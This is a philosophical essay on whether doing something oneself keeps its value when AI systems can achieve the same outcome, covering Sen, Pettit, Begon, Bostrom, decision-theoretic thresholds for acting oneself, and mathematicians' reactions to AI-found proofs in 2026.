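### The charge of athleticism

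All of this makes activity sound like a large part of a good life. In 1993 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen criticized Sen for holding a similar view, an "athletic" picture of people that Cohen said "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". Sen wanted to judge how well off people are by their capabilities, and Cohen thought that this counted only the benefits they obtain for themselves. But a baby gets nourishment from its food without exercising any capability, and adults get health from sunshine, from a hospital drip, or from living where there is no malaria.

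Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended". Pettit, in *Capability and Freedom*, agrees with Cohen that an athletic ideal would be bad, and compares it to a holiday of early rising, hard walking and brisk swimming, with no lounging. But he thinks Cohen misread Sen. Sen values having people's preferences decide what happens, which does not require them to choose or do anything. For example, the police serve a woman's liberty by keeping muggers off her street, although she does not control their patrols.

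Pettit then explains why this kind of passive power is worth having. It must not depend on what the person happens to prefer, or a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. It must not depend on anyone's favour either. Pettit imagines a ruler, rich from oil, who decides on a whim to look after his poor subjects. He brings in excellent teachers, subsidizes helicopters for public use and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. The people live well, but only for as long as he feels like providing these things, and they may have to flatter him and his family to keep them. Pettit thinks they lack something important even if the ruler never changes his mind.

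The ruler's subjects lack power, and Pettit does not think they would have to be active to get it. This is a good defence of Sen, but it does not show that a person's own part is valuable. Suppose the subjects won a constitution that guaranteed the schools and hospitals, and officials ran them as the people wanted because the people wanted it. Pettit's complaint would disappear, even if the people took no part in running them.

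Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, answers Cohen differently. She accepts that people can benefit from things they had no part in and that freedom requires control. She thinks Sen was too quick to call people free whenever events happen to go their way. Sen does not distinguish between a disabled woman who can go out because volunteers always help her and one who can go out because her servants must obey, but Begon does because the volunteers might stop coming. Her main argument is that capabilities are a goal for government, not a full account of what is good for people, so governments can aim to give people control without assuming that well-being is athletic.

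Cohen distinguished two things that people may value when they use their freedom successfully: that the world is as they want it, and that they made it so themselves. He thought the second sometimes matters little. Begon replies that it matters a great deal in politics. She imagines a ruler who sets up a health service and hands it to an independent body he can't influence. The people no longer depend on his favour, which should satisfy Pettit, but Begon objects that they had no say in whether to have the service or what kind.

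Begon thinks that even getting rid of malaria should be a collective decision, in which everyone's preference counts equally. Each voter would have very little influence over the result, but she thinks consulting people matters anyway because it treats them as able to decide for themselves. In her view, a government that acts for people's good without asking insults them, including those who would have agreed. She would let a majority require a harmless vaccine against a serious disease, but probably not one that made half the people who took it infertile.

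Begon's argument is about respect, and it applies most clearly when somebody with power makes decisions for other people. It gives the man with the village hall no reason to write his own letters, because he chose to use an AI agent and nobody insulted him. If the parish council, doubting his judgement, had ordered the agent to run an appeal in his name, he would have a complaint even if the appeal raised twice as much.

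An argument about respect doesn't make participation worth much to someone in serious trouble either. A woman with pneumonia has little reason to care whether her antibiotics come from a doctor, a charity or a machine, or whether she helped get them. She may care a lot about not having to beg, but that is Pettit's concern about favour, and a hospital can meet it without giving her anything to do. Once she is well, the things she does herself can matter more to her because the urgent need has gone. Similarly, the students in Pittsburgh showed the most interest in their own part when the child already had plenty of books.

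### A 60% chance against a 95% chance

We can calculate how much someone should risk to do a thing herself. Suppose her probability of success is 0.6 if she acts herself and 0.95 if she leaves it to an AI system. The outcome is worth 1, and her own part adds *w*, but only if she succeeds. For now, assume that nobody else gains or loses and that there is only one chance.

1. If she acts, she can expect 0.6 × (1 + *w*).
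2. If she leaves it to the AI system, she can expect 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.
3. Acting is better when 0.6 + 0.6*w* is more than 0.95.
4. That is when *w* is more than 0.35 / 0.6, or about 0.58.

So her own part has to be worth more than half as much as the outcome. In general, if her chance of success is *p* and the system's is *q*, then *w* must exceed *q*/*p* − 1. This threshold rises quickly as her chance falls relative to the system's.

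| Her chance of success | The AI system's chance | What her own part must add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | More than 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | More than 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | More than 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | More than 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | More than 8.5 |

The man with the village hall preferred raising the money himself to leaving it to a stranger who was certain to succeed, as long as his own chance was above 80%. If the stranger's success is worth 1, his own is worth 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so his own part adds 0.25. At a 60% chance, the expected value of doing it himself is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, compared with 0.95 for leaving it to the AI system, so he should let the system do it. He should take over only if his chance is above 76%, because 0.76 × 1.25 = 0.95.

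In the experiment by Owens and colleagues, people who bet on their own quiz answers were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to do so. That corresponds to a *w* of roughly 0.09 to 0.18, also far short of 0.58. This range shouldn't be applied to the goals people build their lives around, but it suggests that for ordinary tasks, the wish to do it oneself justifies only a small risk.

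The number *w* compares a person's own part with the outcome, so it can be large because the part is worth a lot or because the outcome is worth little. It is large for a crossword because the filled-in grid is of no use to anyone and almost all the value is in solving it. The same is true of climbing a mountain, and of writing a novel for someone who wants to have written one.

Repairing the boiler oneself in January is not worth the risk of failure, except perhaps for a keen amateur who can tolerate the cold. Treating one's own cancer is not worth it either, even for a retired doctor who would like to try. Planting a garden, cooking a birthday dinner or making a daughter's wedding dress may be worth doing oneself, depending on how bad a failure would be and, for the dress, whether the daughter would mind.

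The threshold also depends on when a person's own part has value. If trying is worth as much as succeeding, as a perfectionist might think, then she gets *w* whether or not she succeeds. The expected value of acting is then 0.6 + *w*, so acting is better when *w* is above 0.35. On Portmore's view, by contrast, sacrifices she has not yet made are no reason to act, because success would at best cancel them out. Someone twenty years in therefore has more to gain from finishing the job herself than someone who is just starting.

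It matters even more whether she can try first and still hand the work over if she fails. Suppose she can, that waiting does no harm, and that her failure does not affect the system's chances. Then the probability that one of them succeeds is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, and it is the same if the AI system goes first and she steps in when it fails. But the chance that she is the one who succeeds is 60% if she goes first and only 3% if she goes second. So if her own part is worth anything, she should go first. People already treat crosswords this way, and it would be reasonable to treat many puzzles, repairs and essays the same way. It does not work in an emergency, because waiting for her to try would cause harm.

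### When other people bear the cost of failure

Let *c* be the cost to other people if the attempt fails. Acting fails with probability 0.4, and the AI system fails with probability 0.05, so she should now act only if

0.6 × (1 + *w*) − 0.4*c* is more than 0.95 − 0.05*c*.

That condition holds when *w* is greater than about 0.58 × (1 + *c*). If forty other households would each lose as much from a leaking hall roof as the man would gain from a sound one, *c* is 40. His own part would then have to be worth about 24 times as much to him as the roof. For a famine, the figure would be in the millions, and a relief worker's part is not worth that much on any plausible account of achievement.

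Even this may be too generous to the person who wants to act. The sum lets her satisfaction offset other people's losses, so a surgeon who enjoyed operating enough could justify operating by hand when a machine was much safer. Most people would say that her enjoyment gives her no right to take that risk with somebody else's body. A patient could agree to it, perhaps to help a young surgeon learn, but then the patient's consent and the benefit to later patients would justify the operation, not the surgeon's wish to do it herself.

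The answer can be different if the people who would suffer from a failure also do the work. Suppose everyone in a village wants clean water and will help dig the well. A failure would leave them all without the water, while a success would give each of them the water and a part in getting it. If they all value their part equally, both sides of the comparison grow with the number of villagers, so the threshold for *w* is again 0.58 however many there are. They might reasonably vote to dig the well themselves. The calculation leaves out babies, though, who would drink the water but can't dig or vote.

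## Which kind of success survives when AI does the work

A person can do a job alone or leave it to an AI system. The system can also teach them to do the job, work on it with them, or finish it before they have mentioned it. These arrangements leave people with different amounts to do, and so with different kinds of success.

### Six ways to translate a diary

Suppose a woman inherits her great-grandmother's diary, 300 pages of German in an old script she can't read. If her goal is outcome-only, she wants her children to be able to read the diary in English and doesn't care how that happens. If she has a participation goal, she wants to translate it for them herself. If her goal is mixed, she wants both.

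An AI system might meet her goal by coincidence. Say a museum has a copy of the diary, and an AI system translates the museum's whole collection and puts it online. Her children can now read the diary. If her goal was outcome-only, she has realized success, though she did nothing. If she wanted to translate it for them herself, she has neither kind of success, and she has probably lost her chance.

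Her own AI assistant might also predict what she wants, find scans of the pages among her files, and translate them overnight. If she would have chosen this, she has effective freedom, which the museum did not give her, but she still had no part in the translation. If she was looking forward to translating the pages herself, the assistant's prediction was wrong.

She might instead tell the assistant to translate the diary. If she has an outcome-only goal, this gives her instrumental success, though she does as little as the man who raised £40,000 with two lines. It usually doesn't meet a participation goal, because she isn't doing the translating. But some participation goals allow delegation. A man who wants to be the one who treats his parents to a holiday can let an AI system book it, as long as the holiday was his idea and he pays.

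She and the AI system could also work together. It deciphers the handwriting and drafts each page, while she corrects the names, adds what she knows about the family and rewrites sentences that don't sound like her great-grandmother. Whether she has then translated the diary herself depends on what she meant by that, though she probably wouldn't count as the translator if she had only corrected the names.

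The AI system could instead teach her German and the old handwriting, and she could spend two winters on the translation. This suits all three goals because the help comes before the work, which she still does herself. But it is slow, and some goals, such as solving a crossword unaided, rule out even a teacher's help.

Finally, the AI system could stand by while she tries, and translate the diary only if she fails. The table's assumptions are that somebody finishes the translation in every case, and that any failed attempt she makes contributes nothing to it.

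| What the AI system does | Outcome-only goal | Mixed goal | Participation goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal by coincidence | Realized success only | Realized success with the result, but she had no part | Neither |
| Anticipates the goal | Realized success only | Realized success with the result, but she had no part | Neither |
| Carries out her instruction | Both | Both, with a small part | Neither, unless giving the instruction is the part she wanted |
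| Works jointly with her | Both | Both, with a larger part | Both, if she does what the goal requires |
| Teaches her | Both | Both, with a large part | Both |
| Stands by, and she succeeds | Both | Both, with a large part | Both |
| Stands by, and has to step in | Realized success only | Realized success with the result, but she had no part | Neither |

The same assistant could do any of these except the museum's translation. Which one is best for her depends on what she wants, which her files may not show.

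### Help that advances a person's own plans

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, propose a test of whether an AI system has assisted someone. They build on Sen's capability approach and start from the person's life plan, meaning the values, ideals and goals that define a good life for them. In their view, a new option that doesn't help with that plan is only a weak benefit. Their example is a smart speaker that saves its owner from picking up a phone to play music.

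Their test can be put in three steps:

1. Take the lives that are open to the person, and score each one separately on every goal in the person's life plan.
2. One life beats another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Keep the lives that no other life beats.
3. Look at the lives open to the person after the AI system gets involved. For every life kept in step 2, there must now be one that is at least as good on every goal. For at least one of them, there must be one that is better.

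London and Heidari keep the scores separate because some people don't think that everything they value can be measured on one scale. This also protects participation goals. Suppose the woman with the diary has two goals, that her children can read it and that she translates it herself, each scored from 0 to 10. Without AI, she could take evening classes and translate it slowly and rather badly, which scores (6, 10), or pay a professional, which scores (9, 0). Neither option beats the other. If the assistant gives the children a perfect translation overnight, the best life open to her scores (10, 0). That beats paying a professional, but it scores lower than the evening classes on her second goal, so the assistant fails the test. If it had offered either to translate the diary or to teach her, she could have chosen between (10, 0) and perhaps (8, 10), and it would have passed.

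An activity can be part of one person's idea of a good life and only a means to an end for someone else. In London and Heidari's fishing example, one person values fishing in itself and another values it as one of several ways to connect with nature. Both people have to take part themselves, since nobody else can connect with nature for the second person, so the example doesn't quite match the distinction between participation and outcome-only goals. Their cooking example matches it better. An older person whose memory is failing may cook for pleasure, or only to stay independent. Someone who cooks only to stay independent might be glad of delivered meals, while someone who loves cooking needs help with planning, shopping and keeping track of the steps.

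London and Heidari also think it is wrong for an AI system to take away one of a person's best lives without making available another that is at least as good. By that standard, the overnight translation was wrong as well as unhelpful. They allow some unrequested interference, as when a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train and his friend, who knows he wants to go uptown, drags him off. The friend knows what the man would choose if he noticed his mistake, has no time to tell him, and does him less harm than the wrong train would. This exception doesn't cover the translation, because an assistant that finds a diary at midnight can wait until morning and ask.

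The biologist's case is more awkward for London and Heidari. If she could have ended the disease herself and wanted to, an AI system that ended it first took away one of the best lives open to her and left her no equally good way to pursue that goal. But it would be absurd to say that the system should have waited. London and Heidari can reply that people are free to pursue their plans only if those plans do not impinge on other people's basic entitlements, which include health. That reply covers the disease but not milder conflicts, such as one between a man who wants to write his village's history and neighbours who want to read an AI system's version now. London and Heidari leave open how to rank different people's claims.

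Their test also applies to the options people have before they choose. Two women with the same options get the same result, even if one translates her diary herself and the other has a machine do it, so the test cannot distinguish instrumental success from realized success alone. It also assumes that a person's values are fixed and covers only one encounter with an AI system. An assistant that offers to do everything could therefore pass the test repeatedly while its user lost the skill or the desire to do anything themselves.

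### A backup that nearly always works

An option can also stay open but matter less to the outcome. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that the woman has a 60% chance of producing a good translation and an AI system has a 95% chance. If the system steps in when she fails, and their failures are independent, the children get their translation with probability 0.98. If she had left it all to the system, the probability would have been 0.95, so her effort adds only 0.03. That is the probability that she succeeds and the system would have failed (0.6 × 0.05). With probability 0.57, she succeeds but the system would have succeeded too if she had left the work to it.

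If a person's chance of success is *p* and the backup AI system's is *q*, her effort adds *p*(1 − *q*) to the chance that the goal is achieved. A better backup reduces how much she adds but doesn't change the chance that she is the one who succeeds.

| The AI system's chance | Chance that she is the one who succeeds | Total chance of success | What her effort adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
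| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.006 |

Becoming a better translator hardly helps. If she raised her own chance of success to 90%, she would add 0.045, and the system could still have supplied 95% of her successes. This depends on the independence assumption. If she always fails on the smudged pages where the system fails, she adds nothing. If she can translate all of them, she adds 0.05, which is the system's failure rate and the most she can add.

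When she succeeds, she still has instrumental success, like the woman who phoned the fire brigade while her neighbour stood ready to call. She translated the diary on purpose, and her children are reading her words. But her effort makes little or no difference, because the result would come about anyway. This is called *redundancy*, and a person can have instrumental success despite it.

Having a backup affects some goals more than others. If she only wants her children to have the translation, two winters are a lot of work for three percentage points. If she wants to have translated it herself, the backup doesn't interfere with that and saves her some worry. But someone who wants to be *needed* has a more demanding goal, because it requires that nobody else would have done the job. A good enough backup defeats that goal even if it is never used.

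Three percentage points can also matter a lot. Suppose a thousand patients each have a tumour, and a doctor examines their scans with an AI system as backup. With the same probabilities, she finds about thirty tumours that the system would have missed, so her work is not redundant for those patients.

An article in Big Think suggests that redundancy could spoil even jobs that societies deliberately kept for people, because workers would know that AI could do them just as well and far more efficiently. That seems likely for someone who copies figures from one form to another, but less likely for a cabinetmaker who enjoys the work and has known for years that factories make cabinets too.

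### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that AI could create "achievement gaps", situations in which people can no longer achieve the things that used to make their work meaningful. Scripter explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) that they judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, the person's causal contribution, what the person sacrificed through their commitment, and how voluntary it was. They think automation tends to reduce all of these except voluntariness.

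When a machine takes over someone's whole job, that person loses every achievement that came with the job. People who keep their jobs may supervise machines, maintain them or follow their instructions, and Danaher and Nyholm worry most about those who follow instructions. In an Amazon warehouse, an algorithm plans a worker's route, and the worker avoids improvising for fear of becoming less efficient. The worker carries out the plan but has no say in making or correcting it.

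Scripter objects that Danaher and Nyholm's argument could support either of two conclusions. The first, that some achievements will disappear, is hard to deny but might not matter if others replace them. The second, that there will be fewer achievements overall, would be serious, but it requires automation to remove more chances to achieve things than it creates, and Scripter thinks that Danaher and Nyholm have not shown this. Scripter calls the gains that could offset the losses "achievement spread" and "achievement swaps". Scripter also finds warehouse work a curious example of a threatened achievement, and thinks that people who serve machines suffer from a loss of autonomy rather than a loss of achievement.

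The worry that AI could undermine trying, and not only succeeding, is harder to answer. Scripter reports that the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther fear "striving gaps", in which full automation leaves people unable to form a sensible intention to produce anything valuable at work. For example, a worker can't seriously set out to supply a town with bread if machines have already filled the shops with it.

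Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that tasks workers associate with agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. If workers lost these tasks, they would need unusually good new ones to make up for them, but exposure does not settle whether AI will replace the worker or help with the task. Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, draws a similar contrast for science, where computation can extend researchers' creative use of their field's expertise, but some uses of AI can displace it.

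The achievement gap also leaves out many of the goals people care about most. Moving parcels is probably not one of the warehouse worker's considered goals. If he works to pay for his daughter's education, he is just as instrumental in that goal when an algorithm directs him as he was when a foreman did. Suppose a robot then takes his job and the state pays her fees. He would still have realized success in the goal he worked for, but no longer instrumental success. The achievement gap misses this loss because moving parcels was no great achievement.

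It also matters whether AI merely outperforms people or replaces them. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan discusses Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost 4–1 to the AI program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Karlan thinks that being the best is worth little in itself. If there were only five Go players in the universe and all of them were bad, it would hardly matter which was the best. Being the fastest human sprinter is also no less of an achievement because a fighter jet is faster. Karlan worries more that AI could keep people from achieving valuable things at all, especially in unequal societies, where the well-off already have easier access to the resources that great achievements require.

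Sprinting is a reassuring example because nobody needs the sprinter to arrive sooner. But if a machine can cure a disease sooner than a scientist can, there is a strong reason to use the machine, and the scientist then loses her part in the cure. So better machines tend to be least threatening to achievements whose results matter least to other people.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which AI development has gone well and nothing practical depends on human effort any longer. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems: shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all the jobs, and deep redundancy, in which they could also do better at almost anything else a person might attempt, including self-improvement.

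Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy if their culture prepared them for leisure by encouraging hobbies, sport, conversation and an appreciation of art and nature. Deep redundancy threatens some of those activities too. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if an AI system could edit knowledge into their brains. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and wonders what would give people's lives a shape without those necessities.

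Brain editing would show that some goals never included the person's own effort. At present, a woman who wants to speak Italian has to learn it herself. If she could wake up one morning speaking it, she might find that this was all she wanted. Her effort would then have been necessary only because there was no other way, as with the widow who had to open the safe herself until somebody brought a drill. But if she wanted to have learned Italian, with the evening classes and the embarrassing mistakes in restaurants, brain editing would not achieve her goal.

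So deep redundancy can extend to every outcome-only goal, even one about a person's own body or mind, but it cannot make a participation goal achievable without the person. Deep redundancy in learning is also a long way off. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that downloading a skill would require interpreting and changing a vast number of brain connections without damaging what was already there, which he considers a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, he recommends reading, thinking and talking.

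Bostrom is optimistic even about deep redundancy. He thinks that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, and that people could find meaning in loving what is good without producing any of it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, so he has not shown that the gains would make up for the loss. Someone who wants an active part in producing what is good would also still lack one.

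### Directing AI

Architects don't lay the bricks, and film directors may never touch a camera, but people still credit them with buildings and films. Perhaps someone who directs AI systems can deserve the same kind of credit. An architect decides where the stairs go and notices if the builder puts them in the wrong place. A film director watches a take and asks for another. Both can explain why the result is as it is, and different decisions from them would have changed it.

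Big Think describes how Boris Eldagsen won a Sony World Photography prize in 2023 for a black-and-white image of two women embracing, then declined it and disclosed that he had produced the image with generative AI. He was right to decline a photography prize because the image wasn't a photograph, but he may still have achieved something. If he rejected two hundred versions for reasons he could explain, he did something like a director's work, but if he liked the first one and kept it, his role was closer to that of a customer choosing a product.

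AI systems can learn to direct too, which is a problem for this solution. Like the woman with the diary and the 95% backup, a director who makes good decisions that the AI system would have made anyway has a real part in the result but makes little difference to it.

Directing also requires the ability to judge the work. The woman who told her assistant to translate the diary could not direct the translation, because she can't read German. Similarly, someone who can't read an architect's drawings is a client rather than a director. As AI systems produce more work that people can't check, more people who want to direct will become clients. Clients still have instrumental success, since the house exists because they ordered it, but people don't praise them for its design.

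### Games and self-imposed limits

Bostrom suggests that people could create "artificial purpose" by choosing goals that include limits on how they may be achieved. Golf works this way, and a person could set similar goals in other activities, such as crossing a country on foot. An AI system that carried the walker to the border would not have met the goal.

People already enjoy contests that machines could win. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* gives the example of e-sports, in which computers can comfortably beat humans, yet analysts expect revenues to reach nearly $11 billion by 2032.

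Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* raises the worry that advanced technology could spoil sport. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift from their genes and training, the contest would come down to who never missed a session. If people could redesign their bodies, the richest might win, and it would be hard to say what counted as an unfair advantage. These changes would make sport duller, but athletes would still have to lift the weights themselves.

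A more serious objection is that games cannot replace goals that matter because of their results. Bostrom admits that artificial purposes may not seem as good as real ones, since nobody needs a golf ball to go into eighteen holes. A scientist could reasonably set herself limits when working on a question whose answer nobody urgently needs, but not when looking for the cure for a disease. Bostrom told Bi that ignorance might become scarce, and that people might save some for later, like a good bottle of champagne.

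The Astral Codex Ten reviewer prefers Bostrom's passing idea of zones where the technology does not work, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse on Everest really dies. But the reviewer asks what should happen if the dying climber changes their mind and calls for help. If rescuers come, the danger was not quite real, but if they don't, people die for a made-up goal.

### Goals that need one particular person

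Some goals outside games also require a particular person to act. If a man promises to visit a friend in hospital, he can't keep that promise by sending a robot. Whether he has to act himself depends on what he promised. If he promised only that his friend would get a lift home, he could send a taxi.

Bostrom describes how other people's wishes can create such goals. Someone who wants to please another person has to do a task themselves if that is what the other person wants. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed to learn that a friend had an AI system write it, even if it is very good. Traditions can work the same way, because people who built robots to perform their rituals would not be keeping the tradition up.

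Parents have both kinds of goal. The Economist reports that Bostrom expects AI systems to become better than humans at child care, so parents may one day not be needed to keep their children fed, safe and cheerful. But he told Bi that continuing an existing relationship has value, which would be lost if a robot took a parent's place, even if nobody ever noticed. A parent who wants the relationship to be real therefore has a goal that no robot can meet.

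People could also create goals like these on purpose, and here the Astral Codex Ten reviewer finds Bostrom's solution "a little gimmicky". Someone could promise to be miserable unless a friend climbed Everest, which would give the friend a reason to climb it. But if the wish exists only to give the friend something to do, it is hard to see why the friend should take it seriously. The wedding speech is different because the couple wanted to hear from their friend anyway.

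Even sincere wishes can fade. Greenberg mentions a friend who still preferred discussing her problems with Greenberg rather than an AI system, but could not say the same about all her friends. A man who wants to be the person his sister turns to can succeed only if she keeps wanting to talk to him. A promise to someone who has died is more secure. The reviewer imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which no machine can do in their place.

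### Achieving things together

A person's part in a large achievement is often small. Most people who helped end a famine or build a cathedral could each have stayed home without changing the result much, but they can still be proud of having taken part. Perhaps people should think of what AI does as the achievement of a large team that includes them.

Danaher and Nyholm consider this but doubt that it would comfort workers who now have only a peripheral role in the team. They compare people who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but is not the performance. That is a little unfair to road crews, who may care a lot about the show and do much to make it good. Their part is secure as long as the band can't play without them. The comparison is more worrying for a worker whose only task is to press a button that the machine could press.

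A group, like a person, can lose its part in achieving its goals. If a village votes for a well and an AI system designs, digs and maintains it, the villagers together have done about as much as the man who typed two lines, and each villager has done even less. They would have had a larger part if they had argued over where to put the well, checked the design and helped to dig.

The most generous version of the idea is too broad. It credits humanity as a whole with whatever AI achieves, because AI systems learned from what people wrote. But people play their own part in achieving a goal only if they act in order to achieve it. If the AI system that designed the biologist's drug learned from her published trials, she helped to end the disease, because she ran the trials for that purpose. A man whose restaurant reviews were in the same training data did not help in this sense, even if he also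 hoped for a cure.

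## Mathematicians and the proofs found by AI

In mathematics, a result is fairly easy to separate from the person who reaches it. A theorem is just as true if a machine proves it, and anyone can use it afterwards. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that some mathematicians had worked on for most of their careers, and many mathematicians wrote about what they had gained or lost.

### What people contributed to the proofs

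The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) are spread out. In his blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it in terms of probability. If each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we could calculate how many primes to expect up to *n*. According to the hypothesis, the actual number never differs from this by much more than √*n*. Up to a million, for example, we would expect about 78,628 primes and there are 78,498, a difference of 130, while √*n* is 1,000.

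On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it and congratulated Alpöge in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account of his part in the work. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that had worked on a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude suggested a length for one chain of constructions that Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

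Alpöge chose the goal and did some of the most important early planning, so he has instrumental success. His part was much larger than that of the man who typed two lines about a roof. But he could not turn the proof into something people could read. His attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

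Anthropic also describes an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis, in which people did less. Claude failed to prove it but found a lesser result, which the company called an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Whoever made the request helped cause that result without aiming at it, which on Keleher's account is not enough to give them a part of their own in it. However, the two Anthropic mathematicians who then studied the result took part in explaining it.

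Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The statement is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, both have one term for every way of choosing an entry from each row and column, so a ten-by-ten grid gives over three million terms. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids writing them all out. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

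The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this the year's most important result in the field so far. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's proof came out later on the same day as Anthropic's and that the methods look similar. Both writers credit the companies and name no person who found either proof. Either proof alone would have settled the question by that night, so by Chockler and Halpern's measure each company has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for its being settled by then.

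Aaronson also describes a result from the same day, for which people did most of their work at the end. The problem was to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, such as towns that need cable, in time proportional to the size of the input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They had checked, simplified and clarified the proof.

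People did even less for many of the results that OpenAI had released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that there were more than 370 of these results and that most came from a single prompt.

### People who wanted the answer

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) told his readers that he didn't mind whether they hated the companies for "bulldozing our garden" or admired them for "opening a new vista". People with different goals might well react differently, since a garden is a place to work and a vista is something to look at.

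The mathematician David Hilbert is supposed to have said that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Any proof found while he slept would be someone else's, but it would still give him everything he was asking for, so his remark passes the substitution test.

Some living mathematicians have said similar things. AI found a mathematical object that people had struggled to find, arguably because an influential 1996 paper had said it couldn't exist. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Engel as saying, "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer". That would be an odd thing to say if he cared only about finding the object himself, since the AI had just taken away his chance.

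Aaronson was also happy to have an answer to a question about multiplying grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* grids, and many of his colleagues were confident that the best possible methods would get the exponent down to almost 2. OpenAI proved that the limit is 9/4. Aaronson had doubted his colleagues and was glad to be right, even though he had no part in the proof.

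The Riemann proof also completed results that other mathematicians had proved only conditionally. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". Suppose a woman proved one of these in 1995 because she wanted to establish what came after the "then". That conclusion remained unproved until Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 31 years later. She now has instrumental success, because the conclusion rests on her work as well as theirs.

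### People who wanted to find the proof

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, it would be extremely hard for any computer to get even slightly closer to the best answer than one well-known method does. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that their nine-year-old son told her a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

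Moshkovitz's messages that night were mostly about the proof. She found the paper horribly written and its central construction "some alien craziness", and she thought there might be a proof with a more natural construction. So knowing that the conjecture is true had not given her everything she wanted. It is hard to tell whether she wanted to find that proof herself or just wanted it to exist. It would help to know how she would feel if an AI system sent her such a proof the next morning. She also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

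Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of an AI proof of the same conjecture rushed to publish a milestone result of their own before that proof appeared. If they had wanted only to know the answer, they could have waited. But they may also have wanted credit, or a publication that would help their careers, and the substitution test requires holding those constant.

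A mathematician can get credit for a proof without having helped to find one. Aaronson retells a story in which G. H. Hardy, fearing that his ship might sink, sent word to colleagues that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He hadn't, but if he drowned, people might believe that he had and credit him with a proof that didn't exist.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, collected his colleagues' reactions in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026). A PhD student had been stuck on a lemma, a small result needed for a larger proof, and ChatGPT proved it on the first attempt. The student now had the lemma but wondered what the point of it all was. A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving because of what they thought research was about to become.

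Months before the Riemann proof, Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, described a "profound spiritual crisis" after AI disproved several long-standing conjectures. Hampshire, who was hoping to become a mathematician, rejected the consolation that people could still study machine-made proofs, teach them and write their own for fun. This is strong evidence that Hampshire wanted a part in discovery, but Hampshire also expected that nobody would pay mathematicians for the activities that remained. A person can grieve for both a career and a participation goal, and probably can't say how much of the grief is for each.

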